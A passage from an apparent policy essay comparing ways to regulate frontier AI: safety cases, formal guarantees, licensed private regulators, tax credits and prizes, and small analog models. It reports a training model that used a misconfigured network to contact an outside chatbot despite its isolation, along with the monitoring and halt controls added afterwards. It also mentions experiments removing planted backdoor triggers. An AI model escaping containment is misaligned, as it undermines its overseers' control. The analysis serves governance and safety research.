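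OpenAI moved towards this kind of requirement in 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

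The safeguards change at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When staff start using the model, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so safety depends more on how the model behaves.

A safety case might claim that a model cannot reach the internet. A recent incident at OpenAI shows how events could test such a claim, and how engineers can learn from its failure what to improve. A model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but on 20 September it used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused its most capable training until 1 October and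 added two independent barriers. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the monitor automatically stops a job if it detects internet access.

A safety case can also be written to persuade. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who worked on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they look for ways it could be dangerous instead.

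*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the arguments in safety cases as defensible. An argument is defensible only if it survives attempts to refute it. A regulator could pay an independent team for each serious gap it finds in the argument, and require the developer to state beforehand what result would make it withdraw a claim. Both rules would favor developers with strong evidence over those that rely on good writing.

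At OpenAI, an internal safety group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will assess the company's models and monitoring from inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This should improve the evidence, but OpenAI still decides how much is enough.

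A law could let a government body decide whether a model can be released. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory federal evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluator could not block a model and that developers could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one government team needs six weeks to evaluate each model. The team could evaluate eight or nine of the 20 models, and the rest could be released without a finished evaluation. If developers had to wait for the evaluation to finish, they would have a reason to submit clear evidence quickly and to support a larger budget for the evaluator.

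### Mathematical guarantees for high-risk uses

A proof is harder to pad with rhetoric than a written argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes that an AI system in a high-risk setting should come with a quantitative guarantee made of three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or some other checkable certificate, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

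Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a minute and an open drain removes 8. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI system can open and close the drain freely, but a small program checks the level every minute and forces the drain open if the tank holds more than 90 litres.

A short proof shows that a tank starting at 90 litres or less never holds more than 95, whatever the AI system decides. If the level is 90 or less at one check, it is at most 95 at the next. If it is above 90, the drain opens and the level falls by at least 3 litres a minute. Software that lets an invoice agent pay only approved accounts uses the same idea.

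However, if a storm sends in 12 litres a minute, the level can go from 90 to 102 between two checks. The proof is still correct, but it assumes there are no storms. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as an AI system that helps to design a virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail, and whose starting conditions nobody could measure accurately enough.

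One approach is to use a cautious model and watch for signs that it is wrong. For example, a tank's inlet could close whenever a meter measured more than 5 litres a minute coming in. This works when engineers know which quantity to watch and have a safe state to fall back on, which they don't for a general-purpose chatbot. A law that required guarantees for every high-risk use would therefore ban many of those uses at present, but requiring them for payment limits or industrial controls could reward better proof tools now.

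The British government's research agency ARIA funds work on such tools through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. Nora Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim, in 2024, was to demonstrate that frontier AI could be economically useful in business-critical and safety-critical settings. The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so fast that it no longer made sense to pay for specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools, so ARIA would improve the tools instead.

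ARIA therefore cancelled the part of the programme meant to build a general-purpose workflow for such systems. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for the second phase of that part. Ammann is now the director, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will build a broader mathematical toolkit and demonstrate it in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is much easier to describe exactly than a river or a patient. But the change also leaves the programme further from showing that a whole AI system can qualify for a guarantee in the physical world.

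### Licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to review safety cases or check proofs. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

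Competition among private regulators could reward them for inventing better tests, whereas an ordinary process requirement rewards nobody for doing so. Suppose the required outcome is fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000. One private regulator checks invoices by hand and charges $200,000 a year, while another develops an equally accurate automated check and charges $120,000. Developers will move to the cheaper one, and the other will have to improve its methods.

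The cheaper regulator might also be cheaper because it is lenient, a problem Gujarat had with auditors. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied how governments should pay regulators, using a model in which developers and regulators copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe developers, developers adapt to how closely they are watched, and regulators lose the incentive to invest in better detection. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

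Judging private regulators by outcomes works for wrong payments, which the government can sample, but works badly for disasters. If private regulators oversaw 20 frontier models and each model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, there would be one disaster every 50 years on average. The government could not wait that long to learn which regulators were effective, so it would have to check their tests directly.

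American states have begun to adopt parts of the idea. California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*), sets up a way to qualify independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Virginia's April law only orders a study. It passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the approach and sponsored the California bill. Two of the three federal bills described earlier also rely on independent verification organisations.

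California has so far dealt mainly with who may assess AI models, so a developer's reason to pay for an assessment has to come from elsewhere, such as a customer, a court or another law. An earlier version of SB 813 might have provided a reason. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in civil suits. For a developer expecting $10 million in claims, that protection could be worth up to $10 million, even if customers ignored the certificate. But it would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm after the model passed, and if a fragile model passed, the people it harmed would bear the loss.

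### Rewards instead of duties

Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that Congress has little appetite for new duties and that governments should reward safety instead. Arbel wrote this in April, before the current federal bills, but rewards can also work alongside duties. Arbel suggests four kinds of reward.

The first is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop medicines for rare diseases. Arbel concedes that AI companies do not lack money, but a credit could change where they spend it. Arbel's example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and then gave the team 1% to 2%.

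A credit can be expensive for the amount of extra research it produces. Suppose a developer already planned to spend $80 million on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $100 million. The government pays $20 million for $20 million of extra research. If the developer also relabels $50 million of ordinary work as safety research, the government pays $30 million for the same extra research. Arbel thinks that elaborate relabelling schemes would not be worth the trouble and proposes audits to catch them. But relabelling can be simple, and a developer could even do it in good faith, because, as Arbel acknowledges, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

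Credits for buyers avoid some of this because they pay for results. Under Arbel's proposal, a business that used a certified AI service might get back 10% of what it spent. In the earlier certificate example, suppose the credit let developers charge 110 for a certified agent instead of 100. Building a robust agent would then earn 75, and submitting a fragile one would earn 55 + 50*q*, where *q* is its chance of passing. Investing in robustness would therefore be more profitable as long as *q* was below 40%, compared with 25% without the credit. A larger reward can make up for a somewhat inaccurate test, although taxpayers would also subsidise every fragile agent that passed.

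Arbel's third kind of reward is a guaranteed market. The US government could give priority in its own purchasing to developers that lead on safety, much as it used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. It could also require the owners of patents on safety methods to license them to anyone at a modest royalty. In the earlier example, a method costs $12 million to develop and saves each of five developers $4 million. If the inventor could charge each of its four rivals $2.5 million, it would gain $14 million in savings and royalties, more than the method cost to develop, and each rival would still be $1.5 million better off. The difficulty is that outsiders cannot easily tell which methods a company used to train a model.

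A prize avoids that difficulty because the inventor publishes the method and anyone can use it. In the same example, a prize of $9 million would be enough if success were certain. If the project had only a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to exceed $20 million, but the government would pay only if the method worked. The government would need a test to determine whether it worked, as it would for a limit.

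The last of Arbel's rewards is prestige, such as a presidential medal or a public leaderboard. Arbel cites two figures in support, but neither is strong evidence. The first is an estimate that an American quality award returned benefits of about 820 times its costs, but it was commissioned by NIST, which runs the award. The second is that workplaces in a federal safety recognition scheme have about half the injuries typical of their industries, but safer workplaces are more likely to qualify. A leaderboard also seems easier to game than Arbel suggests, because developers can train for its tests.

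### Small models for outside researchers

Most researchers who could improve robustness don't work for frontier developers and can't examine their models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every developer of a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, be trained similarly, and come out one to three months later. Releases would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory afterwards.

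Building a small model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the large one would cost an estimated total of about $93,000, including $70,000 to train it and $12,000 to make it imitate the large model, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The benefit depends on whether methods that work on the small model also work on the large one. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models, found a correction in a model with half a billion parameters, and transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger had worked almost every time before the correction and worked less than 5% of the time afterwards.

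These results are promising, but under the proposed size limits an 8-billion-parameter analog could represent a frontier model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. A correction that transfers to a model six times as large may not transfer to one 200 times as large. The small model may also lack some of the large model's problems. The Princeton group found that small agents were often at least as consistent as large ones, so researchers might learn little about inconsistency from an analog. And if defences do transfer, attacks probably transfer too. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before each release, but no check can cover every attack that outsiders might develop.

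### Which to introduce first

| Proposal | What it rewards | Who has to prove what | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that tighten | Systems that do better than the current limit | The developer, in a set test | A repeatable test and a believable schedule |
| Safety cases | Better controls and better evidence | The developer, to a reviewer | Reviewers who look for faults and can refuse approval |
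| Mathematical guarantees | Proof tools and designs that are easy to verify | The developer, by proof | An accurate model of the system's surroundings |
| Licensed private regulators | Cheaper and more accurate tests | The developer to the regulator, and the regulator to the government | Outcomes that the government can observe |
| Credits, purchasing and prizes | Whatever the payer specifies | Whoever claims the reward | A way to tell safety from general progress |
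| Small research models | Research by outsiders | Nobody has to prove safety; the developer must release the model | Findings that carry over to large models |

Most of these proposals would work better with better tests, so it makes sense to fund measurement research early. Prizes and small research models could help. Voluntary grades could come next. They would let researchers check whether scores predict failures in real use, as IIHS did for its crash ratings, and mistakes in the test would do less harm than in a law. A binding limit could then start at a level that some graded products had already reached, and tighten over time. Arbel similarly argues that rewards could build up the tests and good practice that later duties would rely on.

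The certificate example supports this order, since a limit that relied on an inaccurate test would encourage developers to fake.

But a government that waits for a good test may never get one, because few people will pay to develop a test that nobody has to take. The American drug law of 1962 required well-controlled trials eight years before the FDA spelled out what such a trial must contain, and the law created much of the demand for the science behind them. Voluntary grades also miss the developers that most need to improve, because those with fragile products won't apply.

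Delay matters more when the technology moves quickly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". Large developers can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation. However, Lehane would apply the frontier requirements only to the few companies with the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends adopting the safeguards people already agree on and strengthening them as capabilities grow.

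Requirements can take effect sooner for some properties than for others. A bank could impose a limit on wrong payments now, because it can already test for them with old invoices. Resistance to expert attack could have public grades now and a binding minimum within a year or two. No test is yet good enough to base a limit on for rare and catastrophic behaviour, so the best available requirement is probably a safety case examined by a hostile reviewer.

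Each step also needs a date that does not depend on the success of the previous step. Otherwise developers can gain by waiting, as they did when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. A law could name a provisional test that takes effect on the deadline if nobody has agreed on a better one. Developers who disliked the provisional test would have a good reason to help finish its replacement.
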